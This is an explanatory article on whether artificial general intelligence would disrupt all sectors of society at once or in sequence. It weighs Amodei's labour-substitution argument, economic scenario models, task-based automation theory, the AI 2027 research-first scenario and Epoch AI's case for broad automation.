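# Whether AGI would disrupt all sectors of society at once or only some

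## What it means for AI to disrupt every sector at once

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, unlike AI built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Economists, AI researchers and company heads disagree about how its effects would spread through society. Some expect most occupations and institutions to change within the same few years. Others expect the change to pass from one industry to the next over decades, or to stay in a few industries. The difference matters to workers because when one industry cuts jobs, others can hire some of the people who lost them. Fewer workers could move this way if every industry were cutting jobs in the same years.

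### AGI and general-purpose technology

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers plumbing as well as accountancy, though an AGI could still fall short in some trades. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a cognitive definition: an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of mental skills. They propose to measure this with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also defines AGI in terms of cognitive tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as walking. The definition affects any claim about "every sector", because an AGI in the cognitive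 sense could exist for years while building sites and kitchens carried on much as before.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test, and there is no test that researchers generally accept. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* argues that the disagreement comes partly from people confusing generality with level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models, systems trained to predict text, were general but barely articulate. So the arrival of a general system is, by itself, weak evidence about how many kinds of work it does well enough to change.

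In economics, a general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in many different applications. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) takes this definition from the economist Timothy Bresnahan. Steam power and electricity qualify. Deming and colleagues think AI may qualify too, because most jobs involve some prediction and decision-making. AI could meet the definition well short of AGI.

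### Breadth, simultaneity and depth

Economists who study automation break occupations into tasks, which are units of work such as drafting a contract or negotiating a price. O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 18,796 tasks. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Automation means that AI does a task in a worker's place, while augmentation means that it helps a worker who still does the task.

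Measuring disruption by task splits "all sectors at once" into three quantities. Breadth is the share of occupations or institutions that AI changes substantially. Simultaneity is how close together in time those changes come. Depth is the share of tasks that change within each job. Many published forecasts score high on one of these and low on another.

Deming and colleagues expect AI to automate or augment parts of nearly all US jobs, but over many decades, so the disruption would be broad without being simultaneous. The much-quoted estimate that 80 percent of US workers could see language models automate at least a tenth of their tasks also describes breadth, and each job may change very little. Retail is an example of fast, narrow change. Between 2013 and 2023 the US economy added more than 19 million jobs but lost 850,000 in retail sales, whose share of employment fell from 7.5 to 5.7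 percent. Deming and colleagues attribute the decline to online sellers, which use predictive AI to set prices, recommend products and stock warehouses, though they call the evidence suggestive.

In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) forecast that the risk to occupations will spread widely and quickly but stay moderate. They score 236 US occupations for the risk from AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They project that by 2030, 93.2 percent of these occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area will pass the moderate-risk threshold of 0.35. The highest-scoring occupations, including credit analysts and judges, reach 0.43 to 0.47, well below the high-risk threshold of 0.65.

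The breadth and simultaneity of that result depend a good deal on how Gupta and Kumar set up the calculation. All 236 occupations come from six information-heavy groups, such as finance, law and clerical work. Each score multiplies what AI can do by how much of the workflow it covers and by the level of adoption, and the adoption curve is the same for every task in a given city and year. The calculation therefore assumes that judges and billing clerks adopt AI at the same speed, but whether adoption speeds differ between occupations is one of the main points in dispute.

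Gupta and Kumar's paper is more persuasive on why depth matters. Most exposure research assumes that AI takes over single tasks and that the occupation survives with the tasks that remain. Gupta and Kumar imagine an agent that closes a firm's monthly books at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, with one human reviewer catching the errors of fifty such agents. The firm would then have little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the remaining fifth of the work. At some level of depth, a job disappears instead of changing, but nobody has established what that level is.

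### What AI can do, what people use it for, and what follows

People also argue past each other because they measure different things: capability (what AI can do), use (what organisations have it do) and outcomes (jobs, wages and output). They often cite evidence about one as proof of a claim about another.

A March 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic covers AI's capabilities, its use and its effect on employment. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of computer and mathematical tasks, while actual use covered 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026) reports that the study found limited evidence of any effect on employment so far. The usage data came from Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, so they omit use of other companies' products, and the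 true gap between capability and use is probably somewhat smaller.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, make the same complaint about exposure measures in general. These capture whether automating a task is feasible. They leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that decide whether anyone does it, and how soon. Huang's and Brockman's announcements belong to the capability layer too. Someone could accept both and still expect hospitals and courts to look familiar in 2035.

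### How automation moves work around

The standard account of what happens between capability and outcomes began with computers. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, sorted tasks by whether a programmer could write down the rules for them. Routine tasks, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line or adding up accounts, follow explicit rules. Nonroutine tasks do not, because people can do them without being able to explain how. In their model output is

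Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computers, L_N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. The plus sign makes a computer and a routine worker interchangeable, so as computers get cheaper they drag down the pay for routine work. The multiplication makes nonroutine work more valuable the more routine input there is to go with it. The same machine that replaces a bookkeeper's sums thus raises the demand for a manager's decisions.

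US data for 1960 to 1998 fitted the model. Routine work declined from the 1970s, and the decline was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The model accounts for 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that contribution came from changes in tasks within occupations, which counts of jobs by occupation do not capture.

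In 2003, Autor and colleagues listed driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as tasks computers could not do. Machines can now do both, because machine learning infers rules from examples and nobody has to write them down. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the split between routine and nonroutine work no longer predicts which jobs AI will affect. That removes the old reason for expecting automation to affect clerks but not lawyers, though it leaves open how soon lawyers will be affected.

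*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) generalises the picture. It places all the tasks in an economy on a line from N−1 to N, ordered so that people's advantage over machines grows towards N. Machines can do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I, while the invention of new kinds of work raises N. In the simplest case, labour's share of the tasks is N − I, and how workers fare depends on whether I or N rises faster.

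In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation has two opposing effects on demand for labour. The displacement effect takes tasks away from workers and always lowers labour's share of income. The productivity effect comes from cheaper production, which raises output and therefore demand for people in the remaining tasks. When the machine is barely better than the worker, the saving is small and the displacement effect is larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. New tasks also raise demand for labour, which they call the reinstatement effect. From 1947 to 1987, displacement cut US labour demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement added 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement cut it by 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement added 0.35 percent.

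They also describe a case in which gains for labour in one sector offset losses in another. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across American farms between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent. Total demand for labour still rose because activity moved into industry, which used far more labour for each dollar of output. Labour's share there climbed from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. This offset depended on the machines reaching one large sector while another still needed more workers.

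The framework is a poor guide to timing, though. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that its basic versions compare the economy before and after a technology, and leave out the unemployment, mismatched skills and slow job changes in between. It can describe a broad change or a deep one, but an economist has to add assumptions about the speed of adoption to tell whether sectors would change at the same time.

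### The order in which earlier automation arrived

Past automation reached American workers in sequence: farms, then factories, then offices. Deming and colleagues traced the shares of employment back to 1880.

| Occupation group | Earlier share of US jobs | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers and farm labourers | 41% (1880) | 6% (1960), under 2% (2024) |
| Blue-collar work, including factories, construction and transport | about 40% (1880 to 1960) | about 30% (1980), 20% (2010) |
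| Secretaries, typists and other front-office staff | 5.8% (1990) | 2.2% (2024) |
| Billing, financial and information clerks | 2% (1990) | 1.1% (2024) |
| Managers, engineers, teachers, doctors and other professionals | under 10% (1880) | about 45% (2024) |

Each stage was slow. Farming's share of employment fell by about four percentage points a decade for most of a century, even though steam raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold. Each stage also helped bring about the next. Mechanised farming released workers and created factory jobs, and nineteenth-century machinery sharply increased the demand for clerks, whose work computers later took over.

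To compare eras, Deming and colleagues built an index they call churn. They divide all jobs into about 20 groups and add up how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, whether it rose or fell. Sales, for instance, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of jobs between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to the index.

The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, transport's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars displaced railways, and office and professional work grew quickly. Those thirty years are the closest the record comes to several sectors changing together. Change was slowest from 1990 to 2017, when personal computers and the internet spread. *False Alarmism* (2017), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, separately measured churn from 1850 to 2015 and also found it at a historic low.

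Churn then rose, and between 2010 and 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. It was slightly higher still when measured from 2010 to 2024. Deming and colleagues cannot tell how much of this is due to technology and how much to the pandemic. Their recent windows are also twelve and fourteen years long, which allows more time for change than a decade does.

The index has two limitations that matter especially for AI. It measures how much employment moves between groups, so it can give the same number when one sector collapses as when ten shrink. It also doesn't capture changes within a job, such as when half the tasks change but the title stays the same, and much of AI's early effect could take this form.

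Four positions start from this common ground. People who hold the all-at-once view expect most occupations to change within the same few years, because a single system that can do nearly all intellectual work would not have to be invented separately for each trade. Those who expect research to go first think AI will transform software and AI development well before most other jobs, and that the results of that research will then change the rest of the economy. Those who expect slow diffusion accept that AI may prove as general as electricity, but think it will also spread unevenly and over decades, because organisations have to rebuild themselves around it. Others focus on bottleneck tasks, which AI cannot yet do and without which the automated tasks yield little. They expect these bottlenecks to limit AI's effect on output and jobs, however much other work it takes over.

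## The case that general-purpose AI reaches most jobs together

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the fullest argument for the all-at-once view in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026. Most of the essay is about other dangers, such as biological weapons, but one part explains why he expects AI to be harder on workers than farm machinery or computers were. Anthropic sells AI for office work, so he has a commercial interest in people believing that AI can do most of that work.

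What Amodei calls "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would work through a screen, keyboard and internet connection, as a person working from home does, and finish tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It would have no body, though it could control machines. This is the cognitive kind of AGI, but measured against the best experts instead of a well-educated adult. Amodei thought it could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

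### Why AI might differ from farm machinery

Amodei begins with how workers recovered from earlier mechanization. Better ploughs made farmers more productive at parts of their job, and their wages rose. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of it. Even when machines did 90 percent of the work, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. Once combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, people left for factories and later offices. Amodei accepts that the economy has no fixed amount of work, but he claims that moving to other work will be much harder with AI.

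Amodei's first argument is the speed of progress. In about two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. He notes that writing code is only part of a software engineer's job, which also includes testing, installing and revising programs. Fast change leaves people less time to retrain, but Amodei grants that this only makes the transition more painful and doesn't rule out a recovery. Speed alone also doesn't show that most jobs would be affected together, since one industry can collapse quickly while the rest carry on.

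The breadth of a disruption matters as well as its speed. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, even though the knowledge differs. If a technology disrupted only one of these fields, its junior staff could move to the other two and students could change their degrees, but those options would disappear if it disrupted all three together.

Amodei extends the point to jobs that don't exist yet. Former farmers could operate factory machines, although few people had done such work before. An AI with the general abilities of a person would also be good at whatever new jobs its arrival created, which is why he calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, new kinds of work restore the demand for labour because people do them better than machines can, an advantage Amodei expects to disappear.

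Amodei also expects AI to displace people by level of ability more than by profession. Anthropic's models progressed from mediocre to strong to very strong programmers, and he sees the same progression beginning in other white-collar work. The least able workers in many professions would then lose out first, and retraining would help them little, because learning a new skill is easier than raising one's general ability. He fears an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or very poorly paid. This is the least secure of his reasons, because it assumes that tasks that are easier for people are also easier for AI, and he concedes that AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's.

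Lastly, Amodei expects AI developers to close the gaps in what their models can do. If a machine makes widgets but people still have to load the raw material, and loading takes 1 percent of the work of making widgets by hand, the same workers can produce a hundred times as many widgets. Gaps like this have kept people employed through many rounds of automation. But AI companies look for gaps after each release, collect tasks that expose them and train the next model on those tasks. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people took for a permanent flaw, and developers fixed it. Amodei says most such weaknesses disappear quickly, often within months.

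### One model for every occupation

All these reasons depend on how companies build and sell general-purpose AI. Developers train a single model on material from many fields. Amodei points to scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. A new model therefore tends to be better at drafting contracts, reviewing accounts and writing software.

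Copying a model costs little compared with training it. Amodei expects that the computers used for training could then run millions of copies, each working on something different. By contrast, a factory had to build every threshing machine, and every new accountant needs years of education.

A company that subscribes to an AI assistant can then get the new version through a software update, without buying equipment. If the model can operate a mouse and keyboard, it can also work in the programs that staff already use. Unlike a better threshing machine, which helped farmers but not typists, a better model can give a law firm and an insurer the same new ability on the same day.

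A weakness in a general-purpose model can also protect many professions at once. If the model loses track of projects that run for several weeks, that flaw protects project managers, auditors and litigators, and a single fix would remove the protection from all of them. Employment could then change little across many professions for years and shift in all of them soon after one release.

The mechanism applies most directly to capability. A hospital and an advertising agency may receive the same model on the same day, but the hospital needs more approvals before anyone relies on it. The mechanism does not require AI to speed up its own development, although Amodei expects that too. Researchers at Epoch AI also expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating many kinds of ordinary work.

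### The retraining argument

Amodei's points about breadth and new jobs combine into an argument about where displaced workers could go:

1. When machines took over an occupation in the past, its workers recovered by moving to occupations that the machines had not reached.
2. They could do so because the new work needed abilities they already had.
3. An AI with people's general cognitive abilities can also do the other jobs that need those abilities, including newly created ones.
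4. It will reach those jobs within the same few years, before displaced workers can settle in them.
5. Displaced workers will therefore have fewer places to go than in the past, and more of them will be unemployed or take large pay cuts.

The more general the AI is, the less the argument depends on jobs being disrupted at the same time. If AI only takes over many existing office jobs at once, workers face a severe shock but may recover as new kinds of work appear. If it also does the new work, spreading the change over twenty years would only delay the problem, and someone who moved from finance to consulting might lose that job too.

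Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) similarly concludes that if AI becomes a general substitute for labour across most of the economy, realistic amounts of retraining, job matching and help with moving may fail to restore stable full employment. The framework also describes a milder case in which AI automates tasks "across occupations simultaneously" while unemployment is only about 5 percent. Broad change could therefore be under way well before it shows up in the unemployment rate.

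*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper for the Anthropic Institute by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), quantifies the argument. It divides American workers into two groups. The first consists of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who make up 62.4 percent of employment, and AI affects only their work. The second is everyone else, such as builders and electricians. Displaced workers have to search for new jobs, mostly in the second group. The paper follows three scenarios to 2030, and Brown (2026) reported their main employment figures in *How AI might reshape the economy*.

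| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| White-collar employment | little change | falls about 4% | falls more than 20% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.1 points higher than without AI | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

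The extreme scenario comes closest to Amodei's view. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI creates no new tasks for people. They also make it harder to change occupation by lowering the factor that scales a job-seeker's odds of moving into the other group from 0.17, its value in US data for 2010 to 2019, to 0.04. They do this partly because moving is "presumably even harder" when many people search at once for jobs that employers have not yet created. In this scenario, nearly one in five white-collar workers ends up unemployed, while the economy is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI.

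These scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they assume the premises of the retraining argument. The model treats all white-collar workers as one group, so it cannot test whether lawyers and billing clerks would lose work in the same years, but it does estimate how large the effects would be if they did. Even then, wages outside white-collar work end up 34 percent higher than they would have been without AI, so the damage is far from universal.

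That contrast may be too sharp. As Brown notes, the scenarios leave out advances in robotics and the chance that laid-off workers spend less and so cause layoffs elsewhere. Restaurants and builders could lose business this way even if AI did none of their work.

Amodei also doubts that workers could rely on physical jobs or on jobs where people want a human being. Physical work may protect them for a while, but machines already do much of it, and powerful AI would speed up the design of robots and then control them. He is less sure about jobs where people want a human, but he notes that some people already prefer discussing personal problems with AI to seeing a therapist, and that these jobs would have to employ nearly everyone in the labour market.

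The third route is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even the small cost of arranging the trade could exceed what the person contributes. People might still find work, but at very low wages.

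### The forecast and its qualifications

Amodei first put numbers on his view in May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the industries at risk. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026), so the earliest version of the forecast, for May 2026, did not come true. The latest version runs to May 2030.

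The forecast does not extend to most jobs, and its wording has varied. Axios wrote that AI could "wipe out" the jobs. Amodei wrote in one part of his essay that AI could displace half of them and in another that it would disrupt half. A disrupted job may survive with different tasks, so someone checking the forecast in 2030 could find it right under one wording and wrong under another.

The five-year horizon already allows for slow adoption. Amodei expected powerful AI sooner than that, but he thinks, from talking to many companies, that some will take years to use it. He doubts that this will delay disruption to the labour market for long. He argues that start-ups will help older firms to adopt AI and, where that fails, will compete with them using far fewer staff. In that case the older firms would shrink or close, whatever their managers had decided about AI.

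Amodei sounded more hopeful a year after the forecast, at an event in New York on 5 May 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He cited the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He also cited Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole.

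The two ideas share some arithmetic. If AI does a share p of a job at almost no cost in time, and people spend all their hours on the rest, output per worker can rise at most by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

which is 10 when p is 0.9 and 100 when p is 0.99. The work that people still do sets the ceiling, as Amdahl's law implies. Employment then holds up only if customers buy ten or a hundred times as much, which is where the Jevons paradox comes in. They might well want ten times as much software, but they are unlikely to want ten times as many tax returns. A single model could therefore automate the same share of two professions in the same year and leave one growing and the other shrinking. This weakens the step from simultaneous capability to simultaneous job losses, even if the shared-model mechanism works as described.

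Lichtenberg presented the remarks as a change of narrative, but the 90 percent example was already in the January essay, where it described the middle stage of farm mechanisation, before machines took over the rest of the work and employment collapsed. Amodei also said in New York that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, that the technology itself might be the cause, and that the pace of AI could overwhelm adjustments such as the Jevons paradox. His May remarks are therefore best read as describing how workers could do well for a time, while part of each job still needs them.

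### General but unreliable

Much of the case against expecting this soon comes from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. Lichtenberg reported that in July 2026 McCrory described AI's abilities as "stubbornly jagged", meaning that AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the O\*NET database, and complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. Users who knew more about a subject succeeded more often with Claude and recovered better when it went wrong.

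If McCrory is right, a system can attempt many kinds of work and still be reliable in only a few settings. After the same update, a programmer might be able to hand over a day's work because tests reveal most errors, while an auditor might still have to recheck every figure. Measures of progress can hide this difference. In his January essay, Amodei cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. A system that failed half the time would be of little use to a payroll department, even if it could attempt long tasks.

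McCrory and Amodei disagree less about the present than their public statements suggest. Amodei wrote in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and McCrory's forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment covered only the following year. McCrory is also one of the economists who built the extreme scenario. It is harder to say whether the unevenness will last.

Amodei answers in a footnote that AI is improving "fairly uniformly along every dimension", so its uneven abilities may not matter in the end. If its weakest skills improve along with its strongest, they will eventually be good enough for every office job. But whether jobs change together depends on how far apart in time those skills become good enough. If AI's weakest important skill is two years of progress behind its strongest, the professions that depend on each could change within the same few years. If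 it is fifteen years behind, they would change one after another, even if every skill improved at the same rate.

Amodei's point about gap-filling gives a reason to expect the shorter delay, but it applies best to gaps where mistakes are easy to detect. Anyone can see that a hand in an AI-generated image has six fingers, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. But bad advice on a merger may go unnoticed for years, which leaves developers with few clear examples to train on. Developers will therefore probably close the gaps in programming and bookkeeping sooner than those in work that even experts struggle to judge.

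## The case that research and software change first

If AI developers close the gaps in AI's programming ability sooner than those in its ability to do other work, their own profession would change first. On the research-first view, AI companies would use their models to build far more capable ones, which would then change the rest of the economy.

The most detailed version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The authors chose 2027 because it was the most likely year in their forecasts, though their median dates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already moved his median to 2028 when the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

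### AI that speeds up AI research

OpenBrain, the fictional company in "AI 2027", trains its models to be especially good at AI research because it wants to outpace its American and Chinese rivals. Each model helps the staff write code and run experiments, so the next model arrives sooner and helps more. "AI 2027" measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power, and they account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which the multiplier leaves out.

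The last figure in this table comes from Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the scenario.

| Point in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| Just before Agent-2 | Improved Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| End of the story | Superintelligent AI | 2,500 |

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 model by March 2027, which match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. The pace of research only quadruples, because experiments still take time and each extra programmer adds less than the one before. OpenBrain uses its automated programmers to build training exercises for Agent-3's weaker skills, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

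With a high multiplier, the available improvements can also run out quickly. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten halvings, the AI would run out after 18 to 37 days.

In *AI 2027*, most other workers notice little of this at first. In late 2026, junior software engineers struggle to find jobs, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public but at first keeps Agent-2 for its own research. In one ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials releases a superintelligent AI to the public, and the economy grows rapidly. *AI 2027* suggests that by about 2030 AI might have automated enough of the economy to manage without people. On this view, change starts in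 one industry and then reaches the others almost together, so a lack of disruption in most occupations today would be poor evidence that they will stay undisrupted.

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes a related argument about science, describing what a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, which he calls the marginal return to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, AIs doing research would be limited by how fast cells grow, by missing data, and by the legal requirements for clinical trials.

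He still thinks the returns in biology are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, and that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune systems, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

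The essay is weaker evidence than *AI 2027* about which sectors will change first. Amodei argues that research will bring many of AI's greatest benefits, which could be true even if AI took over office work first. His warnings about white-collar jobs show that he also expects AI to take over office work.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued the opposite in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect AI's rise to be "diffuse", with automation spreading through a large part of the economy instead of staying in research. They also expect it to be "salient", with most people noticing effects such as widespread job losses before AI greatly speeds up science.

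They begin with how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to growth. US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, rose by about 0.8 percent a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of that to privately funded R&D. Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 points for public research, which has a smaller budget but benefits more people outside the organisation doing it. R&D's share of labour productivity growth is then

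(0.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 ≈ 0.21

or roughly 20 percent. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how explain much of the rest.

Erdil and Barnett then compare how much more labour and more research would add to output. Labour's output elasticity in the US is about 0.6, so 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent. They put the figure for R&D at about a fifth of that. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they doubt, its elasticity would be about 0.3. They conclude that AI will create most value by doing the ordinary work on which employers already spend the most.

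This is a good argument about where automation would add the most value, but a weaker one about which work would be automated first. An AI company might automate its own research first because it understands that work best, even if automating shops and offices would eventually add more to output. An elasticity also measures the effect of a small change, and running thousands of AI researchers would be a very large one.

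Erdil and Barnett base their argument about order on the tasks researchers do. They took the 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists and judged whether abstract reasoning alone, meaning language, logic and mathematics, would be enough for each. They answered yes for six, including writing journal articles and applying for grants, but only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The most important is handling toxic materials safely, and others involve preparing tissue samples or directing studies of disease. To do the whole job, an AI would need to manage long projects, work with colleagues and operate equipment. An AI with those skills could also do many ordinary jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over many of those before it can do all of a researcher's work.

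The labels are their own guesses, and medical scientists are an awkward example for a dispute about AI research, which people mostly do at a computer. O\*NET also describes that work poorly. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by other Epoch AI researchers, instead lists more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it needs little or no human help. The paper calls these ratings "quite subjective", but a list like this could eventually show how much of the job AI has taken over.

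Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could keep improving itself through better software alone. They would give such a loop about even odds if it depended only on researchers' effort. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage could stop the loop early. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, replies that cleverer researchers get more out of the same computers. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, then improving them ten times as fast would make overall progress about five times as fast. This estimate assumes that AI can speed up algorithmic progress tenfold without many more experiments, which Erdil and Barnett dispute.

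### Objections to the broad-automation argument

Critics of Erdil and Barnett gave several reasons why AI research might change earlier than other jobs done entirely at a computer. AI researchers earn so much that companies would pay for an expensive AI to replace them. Mistakes do less harm than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Few regulations require a human to do the work, and AI companies have years of internal records to train a model on.

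Other critics objected to measuring importance by economic output. They argued that a cure for cancer would be worth more to people than it added to national income, and that a country that automated only weapons and chip design could gain a great deal of power. Erdil and Barnett had also noted that decades of better programming tools had not made science much faster. One critic answered that AI coding tools had only recently become good, so organisations had not had time to reorganise around them.

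Barnett replied that their claim was about output, which would rise much less from automating R&D alone than from automating labour broadly. He did not mean that technological progress matters less than other sources of growth. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the people who build and use inventions, and AI could speed all of these up. His reply clears up a misunderstanding, but it does not answer the critics' reasons for expecting AI research to change early.

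### Proofs, code and office work in 2026

AI's results in mathematics and physics support the view that research will change first. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of its run. OpenAI's AI produced a computer-checked proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) gives the length of the written version as 1,147 pages.

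Ordinary paid work has changed less. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent completed 15.8 percent of the projects to that standard in July 2026, up from 2.5 percent when the index began, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

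A proof is almost entirely abstract reasoning, and a computer can check every step. Erdil and Barnett expected AI to do well at reasoning, and they based their forecast on the other work researchers do. A system that can settle a famous conjecture may therefore still be unable to run a laboratory.

Programming is closer to the self-improvement loop in *AI 2027*. Axios reported that by January 2026, AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. In July, Anthropic's model Fable wrote a program for AI chips that ran 18.7 times as fast as an optimised standard version. The previous best was 14.4 times. In *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) described this as the start of such a loop. But the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster research goes, because programmers may have been waiting for experiments to finish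 anyway.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When they included other developers' models, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

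Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply for the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Computing power also drives progress, so for the total to double, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which gives

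speed-up of labour = (speed-up of algorithms)²

or roughly four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

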